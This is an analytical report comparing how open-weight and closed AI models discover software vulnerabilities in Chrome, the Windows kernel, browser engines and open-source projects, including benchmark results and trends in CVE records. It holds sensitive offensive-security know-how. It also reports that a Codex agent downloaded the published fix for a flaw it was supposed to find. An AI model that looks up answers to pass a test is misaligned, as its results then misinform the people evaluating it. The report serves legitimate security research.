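*Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (22 April 2026) describes how Liu, Shou and colleagues used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to search Chrome for vulnerabilities. Their system, AgentFlow, designs its own harness instead of using one that engineers have written.

AgentFlow works in a loop, which marklee131 (2026) describes in detail in *Daily Scholar Papers Report*. The model first proposes a harness, which specifies the agents, each agent's instructions and tools, and how the agents pass work to one another. A program checks the proposal for basic mistakes, such as a prompt that refers to information no other agent supplies. AgentFlow then runs the harness on Chrome and collects the crash reports, Chrome's output and a record of which code ran. It scores each harness based on the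 number of distinct crashes produced. Finally, the model reads the results to work out what went wrong and proposes a better harness.

Kimi K2.5 proposed the harnesses, diagnosed their failures and powered the agents inside them, so no closed model took part in the search. People chose the target and the scoring rule. Lbath and colleagues rate the search A4, meaning the system worked on Chrome without human intervention. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 did the same jobs as Kimi on a benchmark of command-line tasks.

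Google accepted all ten reports through Chrome's bug bounty programme. When marklee131 described the paper, six had CVE numbers and four were still open.

| CVE record | Part of Chrome | Type of flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4454 | Network | Use after free |
| CVE-2026-4462 | Rendering | Heap buffer overflow |
| CVE-2026-5274 | Codecs | Integer overflow |
| CVE-2026-5280 | WebCodecs | Use after free |
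| CVE-2026-5291 | WebGL | Inappropriate implementation |
| CVE-2026-6297 | Proxy | Use after free |

In a use-after-free flaw, a program keeps using a block of memory after releasing it, which can let an attacker control the contents of that memory. According to marklee131, two of these flaws, CVE-2026-5280 and CVE-2026-6297, were Critical and let an attacker escape Chrome's sandbox, the restricted environment that isolates a malicious web page from the rest of the computer.

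That description is better supported for one flaw than for the other. Release notes from Google Chrome (2026) rate CVE-2026-6297 Critical. But the official description of CVE-2026-5280, reproduced in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5280*, rates the flaw High and says an attacker could run code inside the sandbox, which isn't an escape. Red Hat's own draft score is 9.6 out of 10, which counts as Critical on the standard scale, so the Critical label may have come from a score like that.

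Lbath and colleagues date this step to April 2026, but Wiz's *CVE-2026-5280* dates the report to 11 March and the fix to 31 March. Google's notes, copied in Mondoo's *CHROME-2026-04-15* (2026), date the report of CVE-2026-6297 to 17 March. Kimi K2.5 had therefore found a serious flaw in Chrome at least six weeks before the paper appeared. If T_closed is the date of a report, T_open should be 11 March or earlier.

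Google credits both flaws to a researcher called heapracer and doesn't mention AI, so someone reading only the CVE records couldn't tell that an open-weight model was involved. Google also credits heapracer with CVE-2026-7363, a Critical flaw in Chrome's Canvas code reported on 19 March. It may be one of the four reports that had no CVE number in April, or heapracer may have found it another way.

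Ten accepted reports out of ten is impressive for such a heavily tested program, but the sample is too small to establish the system's precision. A system whose reports are right 74% of the time would get ten out of ten about once in twenty attempts. That may be why Lbath and colleagues grade the result "capable" (most reports hold up) rather than "expert". They give it their highest grade for evidence because Google confirmed the flaws independently.

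Marklee131 also points out that the paper doesn't list the failed searches, so outsiders can't work out how much each flaw cost to find. The Chrome search used only Kimi K2.5, so nobody knows how many flaws a closed model would have found in the same loop.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro on a production codebase

The strongest evidence on precision comes from *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026), which tested 24 combinations of model and agent software on a single codebase. The authors call the codebase Conduit and are keeping its real name secret while they disclose the flaws. Conduit is a gateway that companies use in production to pass requests to language models. Its source code is public, so the models may have seen it in training, but the flaws weren't public when the models searched for them.

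The harness was DeepSec, an open-source scanner from Vercel Labs. It first runs a fast pattern search to pick out the files most likely to contain flaws, about 150 in Conduit. An agent then examines these files in batches and reports each suspected flaw with an explanation and a severity. In a separate session, the same model reviews its findings and labels each one true, false, already fixed or uncertain. Only the findings it labels true go forward.

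Galea Curmi and Wilde added further checks. They grouped reports that described the same flaw in different words, reviewed the source code independently and tried to confirm the flaws with proofs of concept in an isolated environment. They then calculated a false-report rate:

false-report rate = (FP + U + B) / (TP + FP + U + B)

TP is the number of true findings, FP the number of false ones, U the number that remained uncertain, and B the number whose proof was blocked. The measure is strict because it counts every unresolved finding as a mistake.

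According to Lbath and colleagues, 94.5% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's reports were correct. They say this study, in October 2026, was the first in which an unattended open-weight agent achieved an expert-level result. Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed 265 distinct security flaws across all 24 combinations. No combination found more than 60.4% of them in its two runs, so DeepSeek V4 Pro can't have found more than 160.

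The 94.5% isn't directly comparable with Google's acceptance of the Chrome reports, because the researchers judged these reports rather than Conduit's maintainers. Maintainers are often stricter, as curl's were with Claude Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues therefore give the study a lower grade for evidence than the Chrome finds. The model's review of its own findings also raises precision, but Galea Curmi and Wilde acknowledge that a model can discard a real flaw this way.

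Conduit was probably an easier target too. Finding 265 flaws in a project with about 150 suspicious files suggests nobody had searched it very thoroughly. Precision depends on how common flaws are as well as how good the model is. Suppose a model flags 90% of the files that contain a flaw and 5% of those that don't. If half of the files contain a flaw, about 95% of its reports will be right. If only one file in a hundred does, about 15% will be right. We therefore can't use DeepSeek V4 Pro's 94.5% precision on Conduit to predict its precision on Chrome or the FreeBSD kernel.

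Conduit's flaws can't be matched to CVE records while the project is anonymous. Galea Curmi and Wilde used the same pipeline on other projects, and one of the two researchers is credited for CVE-2026-67314 in Axios, a JavaScript library for web requests, and CVE-2026-53540 in python-multipart, which reads form data sent to websites. These records help show that the pipeline finds real flaws, but they aren't evidence about DeepSeek V4 Pro in particular, because the pipeline can run with any of the models.

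### Weaker models gained more from a better harness

Galea Curmi and Wilde also tested whether open-weight models gain more from a better harness than closed ones do, a question Hacktron's comparison had left unanswered. They gave four models a minimal prompt asking them to look for vulnerabilities in a file. They then gave the same models a detailed prompt with advice on avoiding false alarms, plus a map of the program showing which functions call one another and where outside input can enter.

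Each confirmed flaw counted for between 2 points (low severity) and 5 points (critical). With the extra help, the total rose by 86% for Google's small open-weight Gemma 4 31B and by 36% for Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.1. It rose by 20% for the low-cost Composer-2.5. The closed GPT-5.5 gained only 2%, a change within the normal variation between runs, but it made fewer false reports.

So a test that uses a bare prompt will make open-weight models look further behind than they would be in practice, at least on code like this. This seems to be because the two open-weight models were the weaker ones in the test, not because their weights are open. GPT-5.5 had less room to improve because, even with the bare prompt, it already found most of what it was going to find. A model that starts low can gain 86% and still be well behind. The prompt and the map changed together, so this comparison can't show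 which of them helped.

The models also found different flaws. Of all the flaws found, 14.3% were found by only one model each, and some cheap models found flaws that expensive ones missed. A defender who can afford several models may therefore benefit from adding an open-weight one, even if it is worse on average.

### POVGen's five flaws

Nong and Cai (2026) found a smaller set of vulnerabilities during a project with another purpose. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models* describes their system, POVGen, which they built to create proofs of concept for vulnerabilities that are already public. Nong and Cai had found that 73% of the open-source CVEs they examined had a patch but only 16.8% had a public input that triggered the flaw. Without such an input, it is hard to check that the patch works.

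One of their examples, a flaw in the internet-calling library PJSIP, shows why the task is difficult. The flaw came from a length check that left out a small header, but the program failed about 600 lines away, in a different function. Knowing what the developers changed was therefore not enough to know where an input should lead the program.

POVGen uses three open-weight models that Nong and Cai fine-tuned for separate jobs. The first predicts where the program will fail. Ordinary program analysis then traces possible routes from the program's entry points to that place. The second model works out the conditions an input must meet to follow each route, and the third looks for an input that meets them, with a conventional constraint solver as a fallback. POVGen produced a working proof of concept for 74.8% of 250 CVEs that had no public one.

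With these inputs, Nong and Cai also found six faulty patches and five previously unreported vulnerabilities. Developers have confirmed and fixed four of the five, and one has a CVE number so far. POVGen's core work used no closed model, and Nong and Cai used Claude Sonnet 4 only for comparison. Their fine-tuned open-weight model identified 89.6% of the conditions, slightly more than Claude's 86.1%. Without fine-tuning, the same model identified 57.0%.

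The five flaws are real, but they are poor evidence that POVGen can search unfamiliar code. It started from known vulnerabilities and found the new ones along the way, much as Big Sleep made its first find while pursuing a different bug. Lbath and colleagues list the paper only under patch checking, not discovery, and at the lowest level at which a system contributes anything.

### Two cases with little detail

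For *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, Niels Provos used GLM-5.1 to find the 18-year-old flaw mentioned in the previous section. In his open-source harness, IronCurtain, a central agent directs other agents through a sequence of stages that the user defines in a text file. Provos also found new flaws with the closed models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but one find from GLM-5.1 is too little evidence to compare the models.

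The security company Tenzai made a much larger claim in October 2026, in *An open-weight model powered the #1 HackerOne VDP research operation*. HackerOne's vulnerability disclosure programmes (VDPs) let companies receive vulnerability reports from anyone, so a top ranking would mean that many companies had accepted the reports. But Lbath and colleagues classify this claim as the developer's own account without checkable details, and use it only to support an inference, not as direct evidence that an open-weight agent had reached expert level.

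### Z.ai's ledger of 2,436 flaws

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has reported far more vulnerabilities than all the other open-weight projects combined. It launched its Security Disclosure Ledger on 14 August 2026, the day it announced GLM-5.3. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the total as 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel and Apache projects. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) also lists VMware projects.

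At first, outsiders could examine the details of only about 2% of these flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that on 18 August the ledger listed 53 findings as disclosed and the other 2,383 as under embargo.

| Ledger on 18 August 2026 | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 53 | 2% |
| Under embargo | 2,383 | 98% |
| Rated critical or high | 1,097 | 45% |
| Submitted by Clouditera Security | 1,364 | 56% |
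| Submitted by Tsinghua University's NASP laboratory | 325 | 13% |
| Submitted by others | 747 | 31% |

An embargo is normal for recent reports and doesn't suggest that the flaws are false. If Z.ai follows the usual 90-day period, the embargoes on flaws it had reported by the launch would have ended by mid-November. The August reading was taken when the programme was new, so it can't be used to estimate how many flaws maintainers have confirmed or fixed since.

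The published totals do not include the number of flaws fixed or the number of CVE records, so the ledger cannot be compared directly with Big Sleep's tracker or Anthropic's dashboard. The 53 disclosures do not show how many flaws were fixed, since a disclosed flaw may still be waiting for a patch.

#### Who checked the flaws

baeke.info (2026) reports that Z.ai worked with security teams in China and that the total of 2,436 is what remained after expert review. That makes it a more meaningful number than a count of everything the model flagged. The closest equivalent in Anthropic's figures is the number of confirmed findings, not the number of candidates.

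However, the teams that submitted the findings probably did some of the reviewing, and Clouditera and the Tsinghua laboratory account for more than two thirds of the ledger. Their reviewers may be very good, but they were helping to launch the model and had less reason to be sceptical than a maintainer who has to write the patch. The firms that review findings for Anthropic have a similar weakness, but Anthropic says how many findings they rejected. Without that number for Z.ai, nobody can calculate how precise the model was before experts removed its mistakes.

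The division of labour also matters because a specialist team with its own harness could get much better results from GLM-5.3 than an ordinary user would, as the Fider and Conduit tests suggest. The ledger shows which team submitted a finding, but the totals don't separate the team's contribution from the model's.

#### How serious and how old they are

Axios and noze describe the 1,097 most serious flaws as critical or high, while SC Media UK and baeke.info call them medium-to-high. The difference may come from translation. "Critical or high" is more likely to be right, because noze took its figures from the ledger. If "medium-to-high" were correct, more than half of the flaws in the ledger would be low-severity.

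The ledger's severity ratings need some caution because they come from the people reporting the flaws. Maintainers rated Anthropic's finds as much less serious than Claude had. Z.ai's 45% is, however, well below the share that Claude rated high or critical.

According to baeke.info, Z.ai also says that the oldest flaw dates from 1981 and that the findings had gone undiscovered for an average of 26.6 years. That average is surprisingly high, close to the age of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Many widely used open-source projects did not exist 26 years ago, so the average more likely covers a selected group of old flaws than all 2,436 in the ledger.

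If even a few hundred of the serious findings are confirmed, the ledger will be strong evidence that GLM models can find real flaws on a large scale. For now, it mainly shows how many flaws Z.ai and its partners believe they have found. Lbath and colleagues appear to take a similar view, since none of their dated steps for open-weight discovery relies on the ledger.

### The finds came before the weights

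Z.ai did not release GLM-5.3's weights when it announced the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company delayed them because of the cybersecurity risk, and eWeek describes a tiered rollout meant to limit that risk. The delay resembles Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview, though on a much shorter timescale, and does not fit Axios's earlier contrast between cautious American developers and Chinese ones that were "forging ahead". GLM-5.3's model card on the website Hugging Face dates from August, and by September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was calling it the most capable open-weight model so far.

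All 2,436 findings were in the ledger on the day of the announcement, so any that came from GLM-5.3 were found before the public could download the model. During those months GLM-5.3 was, in practice, a closed model available to its developer and some chosen partners.

Some of the findings may have come from older models. Axios credits "GLM models" in general, while SC Media UK and baeke.info credit GLM-5.3. GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 are open-weight, so any flaw that either found after its weights were released would count as an open-weight find from the start. A breakdown by model and discovery date would show how many such finds there are, but the totals Z.ai announced don't separate them.

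For GLM-5.3, the ledger should use the date the weights were released as T_open, provided that the released version is as capable as the one Z.ai's partners used. Using the dates of the finds would make open-weight models look faster than they were, because defenders and attackers elsewhere had to wait for the weights. For closed models, the date of the find is the right one even if nobody outside the company could use the model.

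In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (October 2026), Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could exploit real Firefox flaws by working from their published fixes. Firefox's developers already knew about these flaws, so the study does not show when an open-weight model could find them on its own.

### Which finds outsiders could repeat

A major advantage of open-weight models for research is that other people can run exactly the same model years later, whereas a closed model's developer can change or withdraw it at any time. But reproducing a discovery also requires the harness and the target, and most of these cases lack at least one.

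| Find | Weights public at the time | Harness | Target | Closed model in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, ten flaws | Yes | AgentFlow, apparently public | Chrome, public | None |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 94.5% true | Yes | DeepSec, public | Conduit, name withheld | None reported |
| POVGen, five flaws | Yes, before fine-tuning | POVGen and three fine-tuned models | Open-source projects | None in the core work |
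| GLM-5.1, one flaw | Yes | IronCurtain, public | Open-source program | Not clear |
| Z.ai's ledger, 2,436 flaws | Not for GLM-5.3 | Not specified | 269 projects, most findings secret | Not clear |

The Chrome search comes closest to being repeatable. releasealert.dev's *berabuddies/agentflow* lists a public program of the same name that arranges agents and harnesses as a graph, which matches the paper's description. It may not be the version the team used on Chrome. Lbath and colleagues count the result as open-weight, so they evidently thought the harness was available. Anyone repeating the search would need an old version of Chrome and would have to prevent the model from accessing the published flaws.

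DeepSec is easier to obtain and use, and the DeepSeek V4 Pro result should be simple to test on other projects, but it can't be repeated on the same code until Galea Curmi and Wilde reveal what Conduit is. Even then, a second team could confirm the precision but shouldn't expect an identical list of flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran each model twice, and between 35% and 83% of the flaws a model found in either run appeared in both. An average run found between 68% and 91% of what the model's two runs found together.

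The public base model alone isn't enough to match POVGen, because much of POVGen's performance came from fine-tuning. Someone with the paper and enough computing power could train similar models, since the training data comes from existing benchmarks and conventional program analysis, not from a closed model's answers.

The ledger is large, but its results are the hardest to reproduce. Now that the weights are public, a maintainer could run GLM-5.3 on one of the 269 projects. But if the model missed a flaw that Clouditera had submitted, the maintainer couldn't tell whether Clouditera had a better harness, made more attempts or had an expert who spotted what the model missed.

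## Seven models searching the Windows kernel under the same conditions

The tests on Fider and Conduit ran closed and open-weight models on the same code, but each used a single application whose source code is public. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder benchmark, DeepBinary. Four closed and three open-weight models searched 12 parts of the Windows kernel without the source code, all with the same tools and budget.

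### A search without source code or hints

Microsoft keeps most of the Windows source code private, so the agents read the binaries through Ghidra, a tool that reconstructs rough source code from machine instructions. They also had a debugger to inspect the kernel's memory while Windows ran. The 12 targets include drivers that read disks, the network stack and the code behind the graphical interface. A serious flaw in one of them could let an ordinary user take control of the computer.

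In each search, one model worked on one target. The prompt named the target and the Windows version, dated 9 December 2025, and asked for every distinct flaw that could crash the kernel. The agent had to decide where to look, whereas Big Sleep's first find and many of the AIxCC challenges started from a particular code change. The agent tested its ideas on a virtual machine, as a user without special privileges, and could restart it after a crash. The virtual machine had no internet connection and the agent could reach only its own model's service, so no model could look up a fix.

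Every search had a budget of 3 million output tokens, including the model's reasoning, and took about a day on average. The agent software kept the model working until the budget ran out, so a model couldn't do badly just by stopping early. Despite the equal token budgets, the 12 searches cost $208 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $9,788 with Claude Opus 5.

### Replaying and judging each crash

For each suspected flaw, the agent had to submit a proof of concept and a written explanation of the cause. An automated judge then rebuilt the proof of concept and ran it on four fresh copies of the set-up. For most targets, two of the copies used Driver Verifier, a Windows tool that stops the system as soon as a driver misuses memory. The other two ran without it, because its checks change the timing and memory layout that some crashes depend on. One crash in the four runs was enough. A stricter rule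 would have missed real flaws, since 62 of the 248 accepted finds crashed the kernel in only some of the runs.

GPT-6 Sol then checked the explanation against the crash records to decide whether the crash came from the flaw the agent had described. It also checked whether the agent's model had already reported the same flaw in that target. Two reports counted as one flaw if a single minimal fix would stop both. Fuzzing tools usually group crashes by the list of functions that were running at the time, but one flaw can crash a program in several places. Kim and colleagues tried both methods on 48 reports of ten known flaws. Grouping by function lists gave 20 flaws, while GPT-6 Sol matched every report to the correct flaw.

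GPT-6 Sol, the judge, was also one of the seven models tested, and an OpenAI grant supported the experiments. To check the judge, Kim and colleagues attached false explanations to 30 real crashes, and GPT-6 Sol rejected them every time. Claude Opus 5 made almost exactly the same decisions as the judge. The researchers wrote the false explanations themselves, so an agent's own mistakes might be harder to spot. But people also reviewed the verdicts on the seven models' 334 reports and changed only ten, so bias in the judge is very unlikely to explain the large differences between the models.

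### The results

| Model | Weights | Harness | Unique bugs | Precision | Estimated bounty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Closed | Codex | 116 | 84% | $296,500 | $4,318 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | Claude Code | 56 | 86% | $160,000 | $9,788 |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | Grok Build | 25 | 60% | $57,500 | $4,120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | Codex | 19 | 79% | $68,000 | $208 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | Codex | 15 | 47% | $30,000 | $2,478 |
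| GLM 5.3 | Open | Codex | 13 | 50% | $38,000 | $5,020 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | Codex | 4 | 57% | $11,000 | $92 |

GPT-6 Sol found about six times as many bugs as the best open-weight model. The three expensive closed models all finished ahead of the three open-weight ones.

Precision in this table is stricter than usual because a duplicate report of a real flaw counts as incorrect. If duplicates count as correct, about 95% of the reports from GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5 were valid, compared with 64% for the other five models combined.

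The bounties are estimates, and Microsoft did not pay them. Kim and colleagues priced each bug at the maximum general award for its type in one of Microsoft's bug bounty programmes. These awards are $8,000 for a flaw that could give a local user higher privileges, $5,000 for memory corruption through network traffic or a disk image, $2,000 for a flaw that leaks information, and $500 for one that only crashes the computer.

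Microsoft's updates from January to September 2026 fixed at least 228 vulnerabilities in these targets. This partial list of what the models could have found makes it possible to estimate recall, which is rarely possible. The seven models together found 58 of the 228 (25%), and GPT-6 Sol, the best of them, found 37 (16%).

### How the researchers counted 146 unknown flaws

To find out which bugs were still unknown, Kim and colleagues reran the proofs of concept on the September 2026 version of Windows, which was nine months newer. They counted a bug as a zero-day if its proof of concept still crashed the kernel. This test is reasonable but imperfect, because Microsoft might have known about a flaw and not yet fixed it.

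Of the seven models' 248 finds, 110 still worked. Many models had found the same flaws, so these came to 70 distinct ones. Another 76 came from a second experiment, in which only GPT-6 Sol searched the same targets, with different disassemblers or with some of its tools removed. Of those 76, 58 turned up in only one set of 12 searches, so more searches would probably find others. The total of 146 is therefore a minimum for the flaws left in these 12 targets. It is also a poor basis for comparing closed and open-weight models, because more than half of it comes from the extra searches by one closed model.

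Only 16 of the 70 flaws were found by more than one model. GLM 5.3 reported one flaw that the other six models missed. It took about 600,000 tokens, while the others had all looked at the faulty function early in their searches and moved on. A weaker model can find something that stronger ones miss, as the Conduit test also showed.

### Why GLM 5.3 found fewer bugs than GPT-6 Sol

Kim and colleagues break each model's total into three parts:

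unique bugs = runs × (crashes ÷ runs) × (unique bugs ÷ crashes)

A run is one experiment on the virtual machine, such as executing a test program or attaching a specially made disk image. The formula is true by definition, since the runs and crashes cancel out, but it shows at which stage a model falls behind.

| | GPT-6 Sol | GLM 5.3 | Sol's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 13,283 | About 12,600 | 1.05 times |
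| Crashes | 431 | 76 | 5.7 times |
| Crashes per 100 runs | 3.2 | 0.6 | 5.4 times |
| Unique bugs per 100 crashes | 27 | 17 | 1.6 times |
| Unique bugs | 116 | 13 | 8.9 times |

GPT-6 Sol ran 13,283 experiments with a crash rate of 3.24% and found 0.269 bugs per crash, for a total of 116 bugs. GLM 5.3 ran almost as many experiments, 12,600, but its crash rate was only 0.60% and it found 0.171 bugs per crash, for a total of 13. If GLM 5.3 had matched only GPT-6 Sol's crash rate, it would have found about 70 bugs, compared with about 20 if it had matched only GPT-6 Sol's bugs per crash.

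The seven models traced their finds to 154 functions. GLM 5.3 opened 113 of these but reported flaws in only 13, while Opus 5 opened 90 and reported flaws in 52. Opening a function only means that the disassembler sent the agent its code, so GLM 5.3 may have skimmed some of them. Still, its main difficulty seems to have been recognising the flaws or building inputs that would trigger them, rather than finding the right functions to examine.

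The other open-weight models did not all share this weakness. Kimi K3 caused 129 crashes, more than twice as many as Grok 4.7, but found only 12 unique bugs per 100 crashes, compared with 45 for Grok 4.7. Grok 4.7 spent most of its effort reading code and made only about 1,400 runs, but 4% of them caused a crash, the highest rate of any model. Improving one skill would help some of these models much more than others.

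### What complicates the ranking

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found fewer bugs than Grok 4.7, but its bugs had a higher estimated value and cost a twentieth as much to find. Nine of its 19 bugs were in the two most valuable classes, compared with five of Grok 4.7's 25. The ranking by value is fragile, because one $8,000 flaw is worth as much as 16 simple crashes. If two of DeepSeek's privilege flaws turned out to be information leaks, Grok 4.7 would rank higher.

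The ranking also depends on which bugs are counted. Three quarters of the bugs found were in three drivers that read disk images, and GPT-6 Sol was exceptionally good at searching those drivers.

| Model | All unique bugs | Outside the three disk drivers | Still unfixed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | 17 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | 17 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | 6 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 8 | 13 |
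| Kimi K3 | 15 | 6 | 11 |
| GLM 5.3 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 2 | 1 |

On the other nine targets, GPT-6 Sol found about twice as many bugs as DeepSeek, and DeepSeek found more than Grok 4.7. The numbers are small, but they are a reason not to treat "six times" as a general measure of how much better the best closed model is.

The models may also have found some bugs because their training data described them. Kim and colleagues flagged a bug if Microsoft had fixed it before the model's training data ended. For the three models whose developers don't publish that date, they used the date the weights were released. Excluding the flagged bugs reduces DeepSeek's count from 19 to 12 and Kimi K3's from 15 to 13. The rule is especially strict for DeepSeek, whose weights were released in October 2026, because it flags every bug Microsoft had fixed by then, although the training must have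 ended earlier.

GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's low-cost closed model, came last. The best closed models are therefore ahead of the open ones, but not all closed models are. Luna's 12 searches cost less than half as much as DeepSeek's, but price doesn't explain the order, since GLM 5.3 cost more to run than GPT-6 Sol.

All three open-weight models ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while Opus 5 and Grok 4.7 used software from their own developers. Earlier tests found that changing the harness can greatly change a model's results, and one designed for OpenAI's models may not suit Kimi K3 or GLM 5.3. For example, the judge rejected ten of Kimi K3's reports because their proofs of concept took too long to build. If all ten had described new flaws, Kimi K3 would have tied Grok 4.7 at 25.

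However, the second experiment suggests that better software wouldn't have closed the gap with GPT-6 Sol. In its first 2 million tokens per target, GPT-6 Sol averaged 70 bugs with Ghidra's tools and 23 without them. DeepSeek had found only 17 by the same point, even with the tools.

Each model searched each target once. Kim and colleagues repeated the search only for GPT-6 Sol, whose highest and lowest totals over three runs differed by as much as 21% of the average. The difference between Kimi K3's 15 and GLM 5.3's 13 is therefore too small to show which model is better, but GPT-6 Sol's lead is much too large to be due to chance.

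GPT-6 Sol's budget would pay for about 20 sets of DeepSeek searches, but nobody has tested what DeepSeek could find with that much. Letting each search run longer probably wouldn't help much, because DeepSeek found 10 bugs in its first million tokens per target, 7 in the second and 2 in the third, while GPT-6 Sol found 51, 22 and 43. Repeating the searches from scratch might work better, since GPT-6 Sol kept finding new flaws that way, but stronger models may also be better at this.

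### Open-weight models on browser engines

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap with an earlier set of models. Its benchmark has 344 vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed in the Linux kernel and in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the parts of Chrome and Firefox that run JavaScript. The agent receives the source code, the relevant files or folders, the type of flaw and the type of crash to expect. It then has 90 minutes to write an input that triggers that flaw, without using a fuzzer.

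| Model | Weights | V8, of 103 | SpiderMonkey, of 104 | Linux, of 137 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 49 | 46 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 36 | 26 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 23 | 29 | 54 |
| GLM-5 | Open | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Open | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Across the two browser engines, GPT-5.5 solved 95 of 207 tasks (46%) and GLM-5, the best open-weight model, solved 8 (4%). Browser engines are difficult because a JavaScript program can only reach the faulty code indirectly, by putting the engine through several stages of optimisation and memory management until it is in the exact state that triggers the fault.

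Most of the open-weight models' attempts never caused a crash, much like GLM 5.3's experiments on Windows. The open-weight models also stopped early. They ran out of time on under 5% of the tasks, compared with 23% for the closed models, and used about a third as many tokens. Some of the gap may therefore come from stopping too soon, which DeepBinary's fixed token budget largely prevents. The open-weight models also used a different harness, an independent coding agent called OpenCode. Open-weight models have now trailed the best closed ones in both OpenCode and Codex, so Codex alone can't explain the gap.

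The closed models may have had an unfair advantage on the browser tasks. Codex has internet access by default, and Lee and colleagues found that it had downloaded the fix for a Linux flaw it was supposed to find. They reran the Linux tasks offline but don't describe doing the same for the browser engines. GPT-5.5 still solved 106 of the Linux tasks offline, so looking up answers is unlikely to account for most of its lead.

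A low score on SEC-bench Pro doesn't rule out finding real flaws elsewhere. Kimi K2.5 succeeded twice on V8 in that benchmark, while Liu, Shou and colleagues found ten Chrome flaws with the same model. Their system, AgentFlow, could report any flaw anywhere in Chrome, and it redesigned its own harness as it ran. In SEC-bench Pro, the model had to find one particular flaw in a limited time, and a crash caused by a different flaw scored nothing.

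### Why a gap in bugs is not a gap in months

The bug counts, 116 against 19, compare what the models could do at roughly the same time. The lag is the time between two models reaching the same level, so estimating it from these counts requires knowing how quickly closed models improved. DeepBinary tested only one generation of closed models, so its counts don't establish a long lag.

A large difference in the number of bugs two models find doesn't necessarily mean that one is years behind the other. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna belong to the same generation of OpenAI models, yet one found 29 times as many bugs as the other.

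Models released a few months apart can also differ greatly in how many flaws they find. In *CyberGym* (2025), agents searched 431 open-source projects and found 25 unknown flaws. According to the CyberGym website, GPT-4.1 found 7 of them and GPT-5 found 22, including four that both found. OpenAI released the two models less than four months apart.

If closed models always improved at that rate, GPT-6 Sol's sixfold lead over DeepSeek would equal about six months. Its twofold lead outside the three disk drivers would equal two or three months. Neither figure is a sensible estimate, since the rate comes from just two models on different software. The same experiment can produce very different lags depending on which bugs one counts.

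A better way to measure the lag is to find the oldest closed model that could have matched DeepSeek's 19 bugs. Suppose a closed model released in April 2026 also found 19 on the same targets, and older closed models found fewer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came out in October, so the lag at that threshold would be six months if no earlier open-weight model could have found that many.

For now, DeepBinary supports only a minimum estimate of the lag, and only at the higher threshold of 20 bugs. Opus 5, whose system card dates from July 2026, found 56. None of the three open-weight models found as many as 20, including the one released in October. At that threshold, open-weight models were therefore at least about three months behind, unless one that Kim and colleagues didn't test would have reached it.

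The obvious closed models to run next are GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, because they come from one developer and would all work in Codex, the harness that the open-weight models used. On Vercel's *DeepsecBench*, a test on open-source code, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 35.6 and Kimi K3 scored 17.6, so the closed model that matches today's open-weight ones may well be older than GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 also beat a closed model, Grok 4.5, which scored 15.6. Running Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 would show whether the matching Anthropic model has a similar date.

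The older models would need the same version of Windows, the same tools and the same token budget, with several searches per target to average out luck. Their safeguards could also distort the result. Lee and colleagues had to use Opus 4.6 because newer Claude models refused the work on the service they were using. At the prices in Kim and colleagues' experiment, one set of 12 searches with a leading closed model costs between $4,000 and $10,000, so running three sets with each of six older models might cost around $70,000 to $180,000. The tests would have to be run while the companies still offer those models.

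## CVE records and maintainers' accounts

Controlled tests like DeepBinary cover a few models on a few programs. Most people who find flaws with AI never take part in such tests, and a CVE record may be the only evidence of their work. Lbath and colleagues analysed the 304,028 CVE records published between 2018 and the end of October 2026, so their counts include finds by both closed and open-weight models. Telling the two apart is hard because it depends on what finders chose to write in an optional field.

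### The surge in records

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 | 89,749 |
| Records naming an AI system as finder | 268 | 2,290 by the end of October |
| Distinct finders credited, January to October | 3,987 | 10,326 |
| Share of credits that went to first-time finders | 51% | 70% |
| Share of scored records rated Critical or High | 46% | 56% from July to October |

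The number of records more than doubled from 2025 to 2026, and the monthly count nearly quadrupled within 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Records with an AI credit grew even faster, from less than 0.7% of the total in 2025 to about 2.6% in 2026. But within 2026 their share held steady, at between 2.4% and 2.8% in every quarter.

That is odd if AI caused the surge. If AI caused all of it and everyone else kept producing about 4,000 records a month, as in 2025, AI would have found about 300 of January's flaws and 13,000 of October's. About 110 of January's records and 440 of October's had an AI credit, or 2.6% of each month's total. The share of AI finds with a credit would therefore have dropped from roughly a third to about 3%. The January figure depends heavily on the assumed 4,000, but a lower baseline still gives a steep drop.

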